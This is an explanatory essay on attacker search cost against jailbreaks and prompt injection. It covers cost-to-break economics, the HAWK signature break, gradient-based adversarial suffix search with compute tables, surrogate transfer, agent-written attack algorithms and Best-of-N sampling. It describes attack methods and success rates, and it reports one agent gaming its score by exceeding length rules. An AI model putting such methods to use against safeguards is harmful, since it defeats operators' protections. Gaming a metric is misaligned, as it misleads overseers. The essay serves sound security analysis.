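# Search cost as a security margin against attacks that persuade people and AI models

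## What search cost is and when it protects

Search cost is the money, computation, queries or hours of work an attacker needs to find a bad input, which is any message, image or text that makes a person or an AI model act against its own interests or those of its operator. The security margin is the amount by which a successful attack costs more than it is worth to the attacker. These ideas come from computer security, where engineers have long assumed that someone could break almost any system and have asked how much it would take.

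Theorists tend to think that bad inputs exist, which is a separate question from how hard they are to find. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, argued that some prompt will evade any fixed set of guardrails (the rules and filters that decide which requests a model may answer). His proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses a checker, a program that accepts a statement only after verifying a proof of it. The statements have the form "no program of *n* bits or fewer outputs this prompt". There are finitely many programs of that length and infinitely many forbidden prompts, so for any *n* many such statements are true. But if the checker could confirm one for a large *n*, a program shorter than *n* bits could search all prompts and proofs until the checker accepted such a statement, then print the prompt. This would contradict the statement, so there are truths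 about prompts that the checker can never confirm.

The inference from this result to jailbreaks is loose. The unconfirmable truth is about program length, which has no obvious bearing on whether a prompt is harmful. A filter can also stop every harmful prompt by blocking all prompts. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) allows for this in its own version of the argument, in which either an adversary can always construct a context that makes a forbidden flow of information look legitimate, or the defender tightens the rules until they block flows that really are legitimate.

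Even if both arguments hold, an attacker learns nothing from them about where to look. Vassilev points out that his proof contains no recipe for building the evasive prompt. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) gives a small example of why it matters little that a bad input exists. The possible attacks are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the defender repairs one per round, in order. After every round infinitely many attacks still work, yet each particular attack eventually stops working. A bad input always exists, but the attacker cares about how hard it is to find one that still works. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has applied the same idea to human judgement, proposing to make bad inputs exponentially harder to find.

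### Jailbreaks, injections and phishing as searches

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a comment in a code repository. In examples from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an agent sorting a user's email marks a message about a contract deadline as read so that the user misses it, and a coding agent asked to fix a bug inserts a backdoor instead. Phishing is an older kind of attack that targets people. A glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it as an attempt to get sensitive data through a fraudulent email or website, where the sender poses as a legitimate business or a reputable person.

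In all of these, the attacker chooses a candidate input, tries it on the target or a stand-in, and uses the result to choose the next one. How much the attacker learns from each try varies widely. Someone attacking a chatbot sees its answer within seconds and can try again at once. Someone planting an injection may never see what the victim's agent did, but can test attempts on a private copy of the same model. A phisher usually gets no reply, and each failed message gives the recipient a chance to alert others.

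Research on jailbreaks usually reports an attack success rate, the share of requests on which an attack works. This rate leaves out search cost. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that a success on the first query counts the same as one that takes the whole budget. It proposes marking down each success by an amount that grows with the square of the number of extra steps. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares jailbreak methods at equal attacker spending, on the grounds that a fixed cap on queries can hide large differences in effort. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures search cost in money, as the expected dollars an attacker spends before finding a universal jailbreak, a reusable template that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

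### Cost to break

In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) defined a system's cost to break, a dollar measure of its security, as the lowest cost at which anyone could expect to find and exploit a vulnerability in it. Buyers could not tell a secure product from an insecure one, so developers earned nothing by making theirs secure. He thought a measure would let them compete on security.

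Schechter took the idea from cryptographers, who rate a cipher by its work factor, the computational effort an adversary needs to break it. They assume that the adversary knows the design, buys the cheapest suitable hardware and uses the best published technique. The effort needed to break ordinary software can't be calculated this way, because its flaws are mistakes that nobody has found yet. Schechter proposed measuring it through a market instead, by offering rewards for finding flaws.

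Suppose a company offers $5,000 for a working exploit against a competitor's product and somebody sells it one. A criminal could have bought the same exploit at the same price, so the cost to break the competitor's product is at most $5,000. To set a lower bound for its own product, the company offers a reward for every new vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another for less than the reward would have claimed it, so the cost to break the product is now at least the size of the reward. Schechter cited the precedent of RSA, a security company that offered up to $200,000 for breaking the keys of its cryptosystem. He also suggested starting with a low reward and raising it over time, so that the company avoids overpaying. The tester who can find a flaw most cheaply cannot hold out for a higher reward, because the next cheapest tester would claim it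 first.

The upper bound is more reliable than the lower bound, provided the company bought what an attacker needs, which it may not have. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) treats bugs, proofs of concept and complete exploit chains as separate products with different buyers and prices. It cautions that cheap machine-generated bug candidates do not reduce the price of a working exploit chain to the cost of running the model. The lower bound is inferred from nobody claiming the reward, which is evidence only if capable people knew of the reward, looked, and had no better offer. Schechter's reasoning covers a criminal who bids less than the reward, but one who bids more gets the exploit, and the reward goes unclaimed even though the system is vulnerable.

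### When an attack pays

Cost to break has to be set against what the attacker stands to gain, and the comparison turns on reuse. Let *F* be the cost of discovering the bad input, *v* the cost of each use, *G* the gain from a success, *p* the share of uses that succeed, and *n* the number of uses. The attack pays when

*n* × *p* × *G* > *F* + *n* × *v*

or, rearranged, when *n* is greater than *F* / (*pG* − *v*). If *pG* is no larger than *v*, it never pays.

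Schechter gives the example of a system that costs $1,000 to break and is therefore strong enough to protect $100 from a thief who wants money. If *F* is $1,000, *G* is $100, success is certain and each use costs nothing, a thief who steals once loses $900, which is the security margin. Schechter adds in a footnote that the thief must be unable to spread the cost over ten or more thefts. The thief breaks even after ten thefts, and every later theft is profit. Spreading the cost of one discovery over many uses or victims is called amortisation.

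If half the uses fail and each use costs $10, the thief nets an average of $40 per use and needs 25 uses to recover the $1,000. If each use costs $60, the thief loses an average of $10 per use, so reuse doesn't help. A high discovery cost therefore protects only against attackers with few targets, while a cost per use that exceeds the expected gain protects against attackers however many targets they have. This cost per victim is central to much of the work on the economics of online fraud by Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft.

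*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same equation, but subtracts the cost per use within the profit term: profit per exploit times the number of people hit, minus the cost of finding and developing the exploit. The paper uses it to explain why criminals prefer popular software even though it is better defended. A flaw in a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to find than one in a program with ten million, but not a thousand times cheaper. The equation also explains why ransomware attackers treat all their victims alike, since tailoring attacks to each victim used to take human hours.

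Carlini and colleagues argue that language models can make flaws in little-used software cheaper to find, and can raise the profit per victim by tailoring the crime to each one. In one of their tests, inexpensive models searched half a million emails of 150 Enron employees for passwords, card numbers and similar data. This took roughly $60 to $100, less than a dollar per employee. Conventional scanning software did the same job for $1.50 but found fewer passwords, so whether the model was worth its higher price in 2025 depended on how much money each extra password would bring in. They expected the model to become worth using as prices fell.

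How large *n* can get depends on how many similar targets there are and how quickly defenders notice. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked this out for packaged software, which many organisations install in identical form. The expected profit from each theft is the loot times the chance of success, minus the fine times the chance of conviction. Each theft also carries a chance *d* that defenders will spot the method and patch against it everywhere. The thief can expect 1/*d* thefts before the patch, so the exploit is worth the expected profit per theft divided by *d*.

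With Schechter's numbers of $100 of loot per theft, no failures, no fines and a one in ten chance of exposure each time, the exploit is worth $1,000, so a system that costs $1,000 to break is only just strong enough. If the chance of exposure is halved, the exploit is worth $2,000. Every organisation that runs the software then needs a cost to break of $2,000 to protect its own $100, though none of them has more to lose than before. Schechter and Smith therefore say that an organisation cannot judge its safety by comparing the cost of an attack with its own valuables, because the thief compares that cost with the total loot from all the victims.

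A thief can also automate the attack and hit many targets before any patch arrives. The extra risk from each target then limits how many are worth attacking. Schechter and Smith's formula puts the most profitable number at about fifty if each target adds one percentage point to the chance of losing the whole haul. Identical defences keep that added risk small, so they recommend that defences vary and that victims share what they learn.

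A commercial language model is an extreme case of packaged software, since one set of weights may serve millions of customers. A jailbreak template that works in one session has a good chance of working in the next, until the provider notices and changes something. When a developer publishes the weights, nobody can force a patch onto copies already downloaded, so patching no longer limits *n*.

So far we have assumed that the attacker will eventually find something. Majumdar and Chavan instead treat the search as a race in which attacker and defender look for the same flaw. If the attacker finds it first, the attacker profits from it until the defender repairs it. In an invented example, a flaw is worth $1,000 a day and the defender takes two days on average to repair it after a break-in, so winning the race is worth $2,000. If $100 of search effort finds flaws at a rate of 0.01 a day and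 the defender finds them at 0.2 a day, the attacker wins slightly less than one race in twenty. The expected return is about $95, less than the $100 spent, so a rational attacker does not start. If search becomes ten times as productive at the same price, the attacker wins one race in three and the expected return rises to about $667.

In general, the attacker stays out once the defender's discovery rate multiplied by the repair rate reaches a threshold. That threshold is proportional to the value of the flaw and the productivity of search, and inversely proportional to the cost of search. If search becomes ten times as productive, the discovery rate multiplied by the repair rate must therefore also be ten times as high to keep the attacker out. In the model, it is sometimes cheaper for the defender to accept the expected losses.

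### HAWK and the limits of the estimate

These calculations need a value for *F*, and any quoted value is based on the best attack found so far. The digital signature scheme HAWK shows how far off such a value can be. Digital signature schemes let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK was a candidate in a NIST competition for schemes that would withstand quantum computers, and it had passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

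The warning signs were public. HAWK's security rests on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) showed that anyone who knew a nontrivial automorphism of the underlying lattice, which is a kind of symmetry, could speed up the attack on HAWK enough to halve its bits of security. Other researchers had already found one such symmetry in 2024, and the HAWK team had rewritten its hardness assumption to allow for it. Van Gent and Pulles (Pulles is a member of that team) presented their work as grounds for confidence in the rewritten assumption. NIST was more reserved, and a post in the mailing-list thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quotes its view that HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" still needed to be understood more completely.

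On 28 July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a usable symmetry. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage at API prices. The supervising researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but no expertise in lattices, and mostly advised on project management. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One dropped the key idea as infeasible, and another developed it successfully.

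For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected effort of recovering a key fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the released code has an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. In the profit condition, *F* was about $100,000 plus a week of a researcher's time, and *v* was that running time on one server.

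Nobody had deployed HAWK, so nobody lost anything. Its larger versions are still impractical to attack. Doubling the key size would restore the original level of security but remove most of the reasons for choosing HAWK. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records that the team has withdrawn HAWK.

HAWK itself was no weaker in August than in June. A work factor measures the effort required by the best known technique, whereas Schechter's cost to break also includes the cost of discovering a better one, which nobody knows until somebody has done it. Two years of review had seemed to set a bound on that cost, much as an unclaimed reward does, but the bound was wrong, or at least became outdated when a new kind of searcher appeared.

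A newly discovered attack may not make systems in use any easier to break. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) reports on a quantum algorithm, also found by Claude, that attacks the type of lattice mathematics behind two deployed standards. A group of 21 cryptographers judged that at real key sizes the algorithm would require far more resources than known attacks. However, it changed the forecast for much larger lattices of the same type, and Anthropic now has less confidence in that family of lattices over the long run.

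Estimates for language models and people deserve less trust than HAWK's did. Cryptographers can often prove that breaking a scheme would also solve a mathematical problem that many people have tried and failed to solve. Proofs of robustness for language models cover only narrow classes of input, such as prompts with a limited number of inserted tokens, and no such proofs exist for people.

Search cost also differs between attackers. The $100,000 cost for HAWK applied only to those with access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. An insider starts with knowledge and permissions that an outsider would have to pay for, and a fraudster who has worked with the victim needs less research than a stranger. Schechter's definition uses the lowest cost for anyone, which is the right figure if whoever can find the exploit cheaply might sell it. It understates security if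 only the developer's trusted testers have cheap access.

Finally, a margin measured in dollars deters attackers who want to make money. Schechter and Smith modelled thieves from outside the organisation, and assumed that such thieves, unlike terrorists, will not stage an attack on which they expect to lose money. They noted that competitors and terrorists gain from the damage itself, even if they steal nothing. Carlini and colleagues likewise limit their analysis to criminals after money. They exclude, for example, the creator of the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program, who acted out of curiosity; the hackers who in 1996 changed the US Department of Justice's website to read "Department of Injustice"; and states acting for national security. Search cost can still stop such attackers, but only if it exceeds what they can spend, and Carlini and colleagues assume that states mounting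 sophisticated attacks already have all the resources they need.

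## Adversarial suffixes: searching with the model's own gradients

An adversarial suffix is a string, often meaningless to people, that an attacker appends to a request to change the model's answer. Its search cost is easier to measure than that of most other bad inputs, because a program does the whole search and anyone can count the arithmetic operations it performs.

### How the search works

Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced the standard method, greedy coordinate gradient search, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Until then, people had found most jailbreaks by trying out wordings by hand, and automatic search had rarely worked against models trained to refuse.

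The program needs a number that tells it how close a suffix is to working. The probability of one particular harmful answer would be a poor choice, since many different answers would satisfy the attacker. Zou and colleagues used the probability that the model opens its reply by agreeing and restating the request, because a model that has started like this usually carries on. Let *x* be the request followed by the suffix, and *t* the wanted opening. The search changes the tokens (word fragments) of the suffix to minimise the loss

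*L*(*x*) = −log *p*(*t* | *x*)

which reaches zero when the model is certain to open with those words.

The suffixes had 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, which is at the low end for language models, there are more than 10^89 possible suffixes. Even if the program changes only one token at a time, it has 600,000 swaps to choose from, and it must run the model to score each one exactly. The program uses the gradient to shorten this list. A single backward pass estimates how much each swap would change the loss, for every position and every token in the vocabulary. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes tiny changes, and replacing a token is a large one. So the program keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each position, draws 512 swaps at random from these, runs the model on each to get the true loss, and makes the swap with the lowest loss. Zou and colleagues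 repeated this for 500 steps.

The backward pass that computes the gradient requires the model's weights, so someone who can only chat with a commercial model cannot run it. An attack that uses the weights is called white-box, and one that uses only the model's answers is called black-box.

With access to a model's weights, the method found a working suffix for 99 of 100 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters, and for 56 of 100 to Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Small details of the algorithm mattered a great deal. AutoPrompt, an older method, differs mainly in choosing in advance which position to change at each step. When both methods tried the same number of candidates per step on the harder task of making Vicuna output an exact string, AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and the new method succeeded 88% of the time.

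Zou and colleagues also looked for a single suffix that would work on many requests. They summed the losses for 25 requests, adding each request only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. The resulting suffix worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama-2 and 98% of those to Vicuna. An attacker can therefore spread the computation of one search over many requests.

### Counting the computation

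*Risk Under Pressure* compares gradient search with two attacks that use less compute. It measures compute in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations, and reports totals in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations. The first of the two other attacks picks at random, at each step, from eight stock templates for reframing or disguising a request. In the second, an attacker model rewrites the request after each refusal. The paper tests all three attacks on nine models and uses a tenth to check whether suffixes found on one model work on another. The requests came from two benchmarks, HarmBench (200 requests) and JailbreakBench (100). Each attack had at most ten steps per request, and after every step a judge model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, classified the answer as harmful or not.

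Running a model with *N* parameters over *L* tokens takes about 2*NL* FLOPs. One step of gradient search therefore costs

(128 + 3) × 2*N* × *L*(prompt) + 2*N* × *L*(answer) + 2*N*(judge) × *L*(judge)

The 128 is the number of candidate swaps the program scores, a quarter of the number Zou and colleagues used, and the 3 covers the backward pass. *L*(prompt) is the length of the request plus the suffix. A template attack uses compute only for the answer and the judge.

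Typical lengths in the study are 100 tokens for a prompt and 250 tokens for an answer. With a target of 7 billion parameters, the candidates and the gradient take 131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100 FLOPs, or about 183 TFLOPs. The answer takes 2 × 7 billion × 250 FLOPs, or 3.5 TFLOPs. Excluding the judge, one step of gradient search takes as much compute as 53 template attempts.

The formula suggests that the published totals include the judge, and they probably do, but with a shorter input than the paper reports. The researchers give the judge's typical input as 1,800 to 2,200 tokens. At that length, a judge with 8 billion parameters would need at least 29 TFLOPs per verdict, yet the published total for templates against the smallest model is 8.2 TFLOPs. An input of about 500 tokens would fit that total, since the verdict would take 8 TFLOPs and the small model's answer about a quarter of a TFLOP.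 According to the appendix, the program cut each request to 1,000 characters and each answer to 1,500 before judging, which is also much closer to 500 tokens than to 2,000.

The researchers plotted what they call a risk-compute curve, which shows the average computation per request against the share of requests broken within each budget, from one step to ten. Compute to 50% risk is the average computation at the smallest budget at which the attack breaks at least half the requests. An attack stops as soon as it succeeds, so easy requests pull the average down.

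The table gives compute to 50% risk on HarmBench in TFLOPs, with the share of requests broken within ten steps in brackets. Tulu 3 appears four times because its developers released a version after each stage of training. The first is a base model that only predicts text. The other three were released after, in order, fine-tuning on example answers (SFT), training on pairs of better and worse answers (DPO), and reinforcement learning on tasks a program can mark (RLVR).

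| Target model | Gradient search | Rewriting by an attacker model | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after SFT | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, after RLVR | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20 (99%) | 16 (99%) | 8 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 174 (81%) | 34 (97%) | 13 (98%) |
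| Qwen2.5 7B | 400 (73%) | 39 (97%) | 23 (94%) |
| Qwen3 4B | not reached (36%) | 31 (98%) | 21 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B SafeRL | 189 (67%) | 45 (75%) | 25 (83%) |
| Qwen3 8B, suffixes from another model | not reached (15%) | not run | not run |

The base model's 59 TFLOPs is less compute than one full step of gradient search uses on a model of that size, presumably because many requests succeeded before the search had changed anything.

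The models ranked in almost the same order on JailbreakBench, though the two benchmarks share some requests. The success rates depend on a judge that can make mistakes. In one example from the appendix, an attacker model started from a request about using a piracy site without getting caught. By the tenth step it had turned this into a question about downloading open-source software, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a success.

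### The cheapest attack sets the margin

From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, the computation needed for gradient search rises 20-fold, from 20 to 400 TFLOPs, while that for templates rises less than threefold, from 8 to 23. The researchers conclude that size protects a model well against attacks that need a lot of computation and poorly against those that need little. However, the judge may account for much of this contrast. If each verdict takes 8 TFLOPs, templates needed about one attempt on the small model and two on the large one. Subtracting the judge's share leaves the target's own computation, which rises nearly 30-fold for templates, from about a quarter of a TFLOP to about 7, and about 30-fold for gradient search. The success rates are better evidence for the conclusion, since gradient search fell from 99% to 73% and templates only from 99% to 94%.

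Either way, an attacker who can choose will use templates on the 7B model, which take 23 TFLOPs, so the 400 TFLOPs needed for gradient search don't protect it. Schechter's cost to break counts only the attack that needs the least compute, which was the template attack in every row where the researchers ran all three attacks. Increasing the compute needed for a harder attack therefore adds nothing to the margin while an easier one still works. Gradient search never broke half the requests to Qwen3 4B, but templates did so with 21 TFLOPs.

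The attack that works with the least computation may differ by request. Templates failed on 14% of requests to Qwen3 4B and rewriting failed on 2%, so someone who needs one particular answer may have to use rewriting, which takes more computation. The computation needed also varies by subject. For the SafeRL version of Qwen3 4B, which had extra reinforcement learning for safety, templates needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% risk on harassment as on cybercrime. An average over all categories therefore overstates the protection against someone who wants help with hacking.

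More training sometimes made a model easier to break. Fine-tuning on example answers raised the compute needed to break Tulu 3 with templates from 9 to 52 TFLOPs, but the next two stages reduced it to 41 and then 26. Over those two stages, the attack success rate within ten steps rose from 50% to 90%. The researchers suggest that the preference data contained few adversarial examples and that the last stage rewarded correct answers over careful refusals, but they did not test either explanation. Developers normally release the final version, which in this case was easier to break than an earlier one.

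Safety training also had a mixed effect. The SafeRL version of Qwen3 4B took somewhat more effort to break with templates or rewriting than the ordinary version, but gradient search worked on 67% of requests instead of 36%. SafeRL had trained on attacks in natural language, and the researchers think the odd token sequences from gradient search fall outside what it learned. Its weaker resistance to gradient search hardly affects this model's security margin, because templates took less effort than gradient search both before and after safety training.

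### Dollars, steps and queries

All these attacks cost very little money. Gradient search against one model took 3 to 10 hours on a single L40S graphics card for 200 requests, while the other two attacks each took half an hour to an hour. The researchers give no prices, but if the card rents for $1 an hour, gradient search cost between 1.5 and 5 cents per request, and the other attacks between a quarter and half a cent. The cost of computation is therefore no real obstacle for anyone who has the weights of such a model and a ready-made attack program, if a harmful answer is worth even a dollar to them.

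Ten steps is also a very short search. On a 7-billion-parameter model, ten steps with 128 candidates use about 1,900 TFLOPs without the judge. The original settings of 500 steps with 512 candidates use about 360,000, roughly 190 times as much. At the upper end of the dollar estimate, the original settings would cost nearly $10 per request. The published tables mark a cost as infinite when the attack did not reach 50% risk, but this means only that ten steps were not enough.

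Some models take longer to break. *AnchorRep* (2026) reports that gradient search with the original settings, tested on 100 requests per model, succeeded on 77% of requests to a Mistral model but only 5% of those to Llama-3-8B. The paper attributes Llama's resistance to Meta's refusal training.

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, object to using FLOPs as the single measure of an attacker's effort. Outsiders cannot know how many FLOPs a closed model uses, and computation and queries limit an attacker in different ways. Anyone can rent more computation, but repeated queries to a commercial model may lead to a rate limit, an abuse warning or a suspended account. They therefore count queries to the target and record the use of attacker models separately.

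By this count, simple templates also do well, at least on older models. A set of eight hand-written templates succeeded on 91% of HarmBench requests on average across five models, a higher rate than seven of the eight automated methods that had up to 100 queries each. On newer closed models, with a different benchmark and judge, the same templates succeeded on 33% of requests to GPT-5 and 11% each to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An attack that first has a small model reword the request reached 85% on GPT-5 within 20 queries. So old templates no longer determine the security margin for every model, and the search cost measured on a small open model may be a poor guide to the search cost on a commercial one.

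### Transfer from a surrogate model

Attackers can't compute the gradient of a model whose weights are private, but they can run the search on an open model, called a surrogate, and send the finished suffix to the private model. The provider cannot see or interrupt the search because it runs on the attackers' own hardware.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on two families of open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and tested them on closed models with 388 requests. At least one of four suffixes worked for 87% of the requests on GPT-3.5, 66% on PaLM-2 and 47% on GPT-4, but only 2% on Claude 2. They thought the GPT models might be more vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. Searching for longer did not always help. In the second half of the 500 optimisation steps, the loss on the open models kept falling slowly, but the suffixes succeeded less often on the closed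 models, a sign that they were overfitting to the open ones.

More recent rates are much lower. In *Risk Under Pressure*, suffixes from a surrogate model succeeded on 15% of HarmBench requests and 6% of JailbreakBench requests to Qwen3 8B, an open model standing in for a closed one. The paper names the surrogate as Tulu 3 8B in the set-up but as Qwen2.5 0.5B in the results. If it was the smaller model, each search step took about 13 TFLOPs, against about 210 for a step on the target itself. But success levelled off after the first few steps, so using the saved compute for more steps would not have produced many more successes.

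Suffixes seem to transfer better between closely related models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested whether suffixes that worked as prompt injections on Qwen3-4B also worked on other models without further optimisation. They worked about 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and under 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. At a 2% success rate, an attacker must send about 50 queries for each success, even if it does not matter which request succeeds, and the provider can see every query.

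The standard loss may be partly responsible for these low rates. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* describes an objective that also directly deactivates the feature behind a model's refusals. The researchers found that a single surrogate and a single request were enough for the search, and the resulting suffixes transferred to GPT-4o at a rate of 76%. GPT-4o is older than GPT-5, so this does not show that the attack would work on the newer models. But the rate of under 2% was measured with one search method and its surrogate, and another method might do better.

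### Search algorithms written by AI agents

Gradient search has had more than 30 successors and variants, most of them written by people. *Claudini* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents wrote new ones. The main agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a library of 33 existing methods with their results, and a program that tested new methods under a fixed limit on computation. In each round, the agent used the results so far to write a new search algorithm, rather than a suffix, and then ran it.

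The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe and can be used as a filter for other systems. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request. The researchers then tested them on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, allowing 300,000 TFLOPs for each. The best older method got 47.5% of the requests past the filter. The best algorithms from two separate runs got 75% and 80% past it, although an appendix gives the 75% result as only 40%.

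In a second experiment, the agent wrote algorithms to make three small models output random strings of tokens, a task with no harmful content. The researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist it. They tried to make the model print one fixed word instead of doing the user's task. The best agent-written methods succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best older method, even after the older methods' settings were tuned automatically.

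The agents mostly combined parts of published methods and adjusted their settings. They did far worse without the library, but with it they found methods that beat everything in it. Late in one run, Claude also started to game the score, for example by making the suffix longer than the rules allowed, which did not help on the held-out requests. The search was cheap. The Claude runs used a $200 subscription and five A100 graphics cards. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that the researchers used through a $20 subscription, arrived at a method that also succeeded in every test case against Meta-SecAlign-70B. The researchers released all the algorithms, so later attackers can use them without paying for the search.

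Any search cost measured with a fixed algorithm is therefore only an upper bound, as HAWK's work factor was. *Risk Under Pressure* used the 2023 method, which ranked eighth among the older methods before tuning in *Claudini*'s random-token test. Its average loss was 4.43, compared with 1.85 for the best agent-written methods. The 5% success rate on Llama-3-8B also comes from the 2023 method. On that model, which the agents never worked on, an agent-written algorithm reduced the loss from 3.55 to 0.40. Forcing random tokens is a different task from overcoming a refusal, so the new success rate on harmful requests is unknown, but there is little reason to expect it to stay at 5%.

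Because the researchers held computation fixed, their results show how much more often an attack works, but not how much less computation a given success now takes. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) measured a saving of that kind in small-scale tests on Google's Gemma models. A variant that adjusts blends of tokens before settling on actual ones ran about 33 times faster than the original search and worked at least as well. If a saving of this size carried over to Qwen2.5 7B, the target's share of the computation would fall from about 370 TFLOPs to about 11, close to the 7 or so that templates take on the same count.

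The agent-written algorithms still need the target's weights. Some of their suffixes may not work as ordinary text, because the program fed token IDs directly into the model, and the same characters typed into a chat window can split into different tokens. Closed models are still protected from gradient search mainly because attackers lack their weights, and that protection lasts only as long as suffixes found on open models transfer poorly to closed ones.

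## Repeated attempts: how success grows with the number of tries

An attacker who cannot see a model's weights can still ask it again. Chatbots normally pick each token at random from the likely candidates, so a request that fails nine times may succeed on the tenth. Call the chance of success per try *p*, and suppose that each try is independent of the others. The attacker then needs 1/*p* tries on average, and the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is

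1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker needs 100 tries on average. The attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries and needs 299 for a 95% chance. If each try has a 0.01% chance, the average rises to 10,000 tries, and 100 tries have only a 1% chance of success. At one cent per try, the average cost is $1 at the higher success rate and $100 at the lower one. Someone who tests the model once per request will hardly notice the difference, since it refuses at least 99% of the time in both cases.

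### Best-of-N sampling

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) automated this search in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their program also made small random changes to the request before each try, such as altering its capitalisation, while keeping it readable. It stopped when a judge model found a harmful answer or after 10,000 failed tries.

The attack targeted the leading models of 2024 with 159 requests from HarmBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain wording. With random changes to the requests, this rose to 41% within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. The corresponding rates for GPT-4o were 50% and 89%. The 100-try attack on GPT-4o cost $9, probably for the whole set, which would be about 11 cents for each request that succeeded.

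More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, 63% of runs of 100 harmless answers will contain at least one false flag. Hughes and colleagues therefore read every flagged answer themselves.

Within 500 tries, the random changes succeeded on 68% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.5 times as many as resending the plain request did. When the researchers turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words, resending the plain request hardly helped. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment that accidentally had the same problem. It sent one fixed wording per request to a model with its randomness turned off, so its hundred tries differed only through small irregularities in how the server processed them. The paper recommends reporting how many distinct responses the tries produced, because tries that repeat the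 same response shouldn't be counted separately.

A wording that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time. An attacker reusing it would therefore need several attempts per success on average, so spreading the search effort over many uses saves less than it would with a reliable template.

### Why the average follows a power law

Hughes and colleagues found that the average success rate over all requests followed a simple curve for most models:

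−log(average success rate) ≈ *a* × *N*^(−*b*)

When success rates are high, the left side is close to the share of requests still unbroken. Under this power law, every tenfold increase in tries shrinks that share by the same factor. This is surprising because the chance that a single request is still unbroken after *N* tries is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which falls exponentially. With *p* at 5%, that chance is 60% after 10 tries, 0.6% after 100 and practically zero after 1,000.

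The two patterns are compatible if *p* varies widely between requests, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). The table gives the expected number still unbroken from an invented set of 160 requests, most of them easy and a few extremely hard.

| Chance per try | Requests | After 10 tries | After 100 | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
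|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 40 | 36 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 20 | 18 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| All | 160 | 104 | 53 | 26 | 13 |

Each row falls exponentially, but the total halves with every tenfold increase in tries, which is a power law with *b* of about 0.3. By 1,000 tries the 120 easiest requests no longer matter, and the total depends entirely on the hard ones. Schaeffer and colleagues proved the general result that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* if and only if the density of requests near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1). They confirmed in the Best-of-N data that the failure rate on each request fell exponentially. The one exception to the power law was Llama 3 8B, where success rose faster than any power law. They explained that the attack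 broke every request within the budget, so there was no tail of very hard ones.

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the exponent grows slowly with *N* rather than staying fixed. In its model, the logarithm of *p* roughly follows a bell curve across requests, which leaves fewer extremely hard requests than a power law requires. Repeated attempts therefore succeed somewhat more often than a power law predicts. This fits an error that Hughes and colleagues noticed when they used the first 1,000 tries to forecast success at 10,000. Their forecasts for text were off by 4.4 percentage points on average, but were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates.

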